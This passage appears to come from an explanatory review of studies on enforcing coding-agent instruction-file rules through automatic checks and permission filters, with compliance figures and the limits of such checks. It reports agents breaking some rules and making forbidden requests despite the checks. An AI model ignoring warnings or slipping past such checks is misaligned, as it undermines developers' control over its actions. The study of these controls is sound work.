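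In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) tested a system that turns the rules in instruction files into automatic checks. For example, the instruction file for Microsoft's code editor VS Code bans the command "npm run compile". When an agent tries to run it, the system stops the command and displays the rule so the agent can choose another method. Other checks examine the code for banned patterns or misplaced files. On 300 programming tasks, compliance was 88.3% with the checks, 67.0% with the rules only in the prompt, and 50.3% when a language model reviewed the work. The checks did not make the agents worse at solving the tasks.

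Even with the checks, agents broke some rules. Most of these checks give feedback that the agent may not act on, and they give only a warning for rules that require judgement. A permission limit is stricter than these checks. Dhuri placed a filter between the agents and a simulated service, and it blocked every forbidden request regardless of what the rules file contained. The agents made too few forbidden requests for the study to show whether the rules file discouraged them.

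Checks can also contain mistakes, as the faulty programs in the study by Voria and colleagues show, so a developer should test each check by deliberately breaking the rule it enforces. Some rules are also hard to express in code. A program can hold every email that changes an order until the buyer approves it, including the one that moves her yoghurt delivery. But she would still need to know about page 31 to see that she shouldn't send that email, because the new date restarts the notice period.
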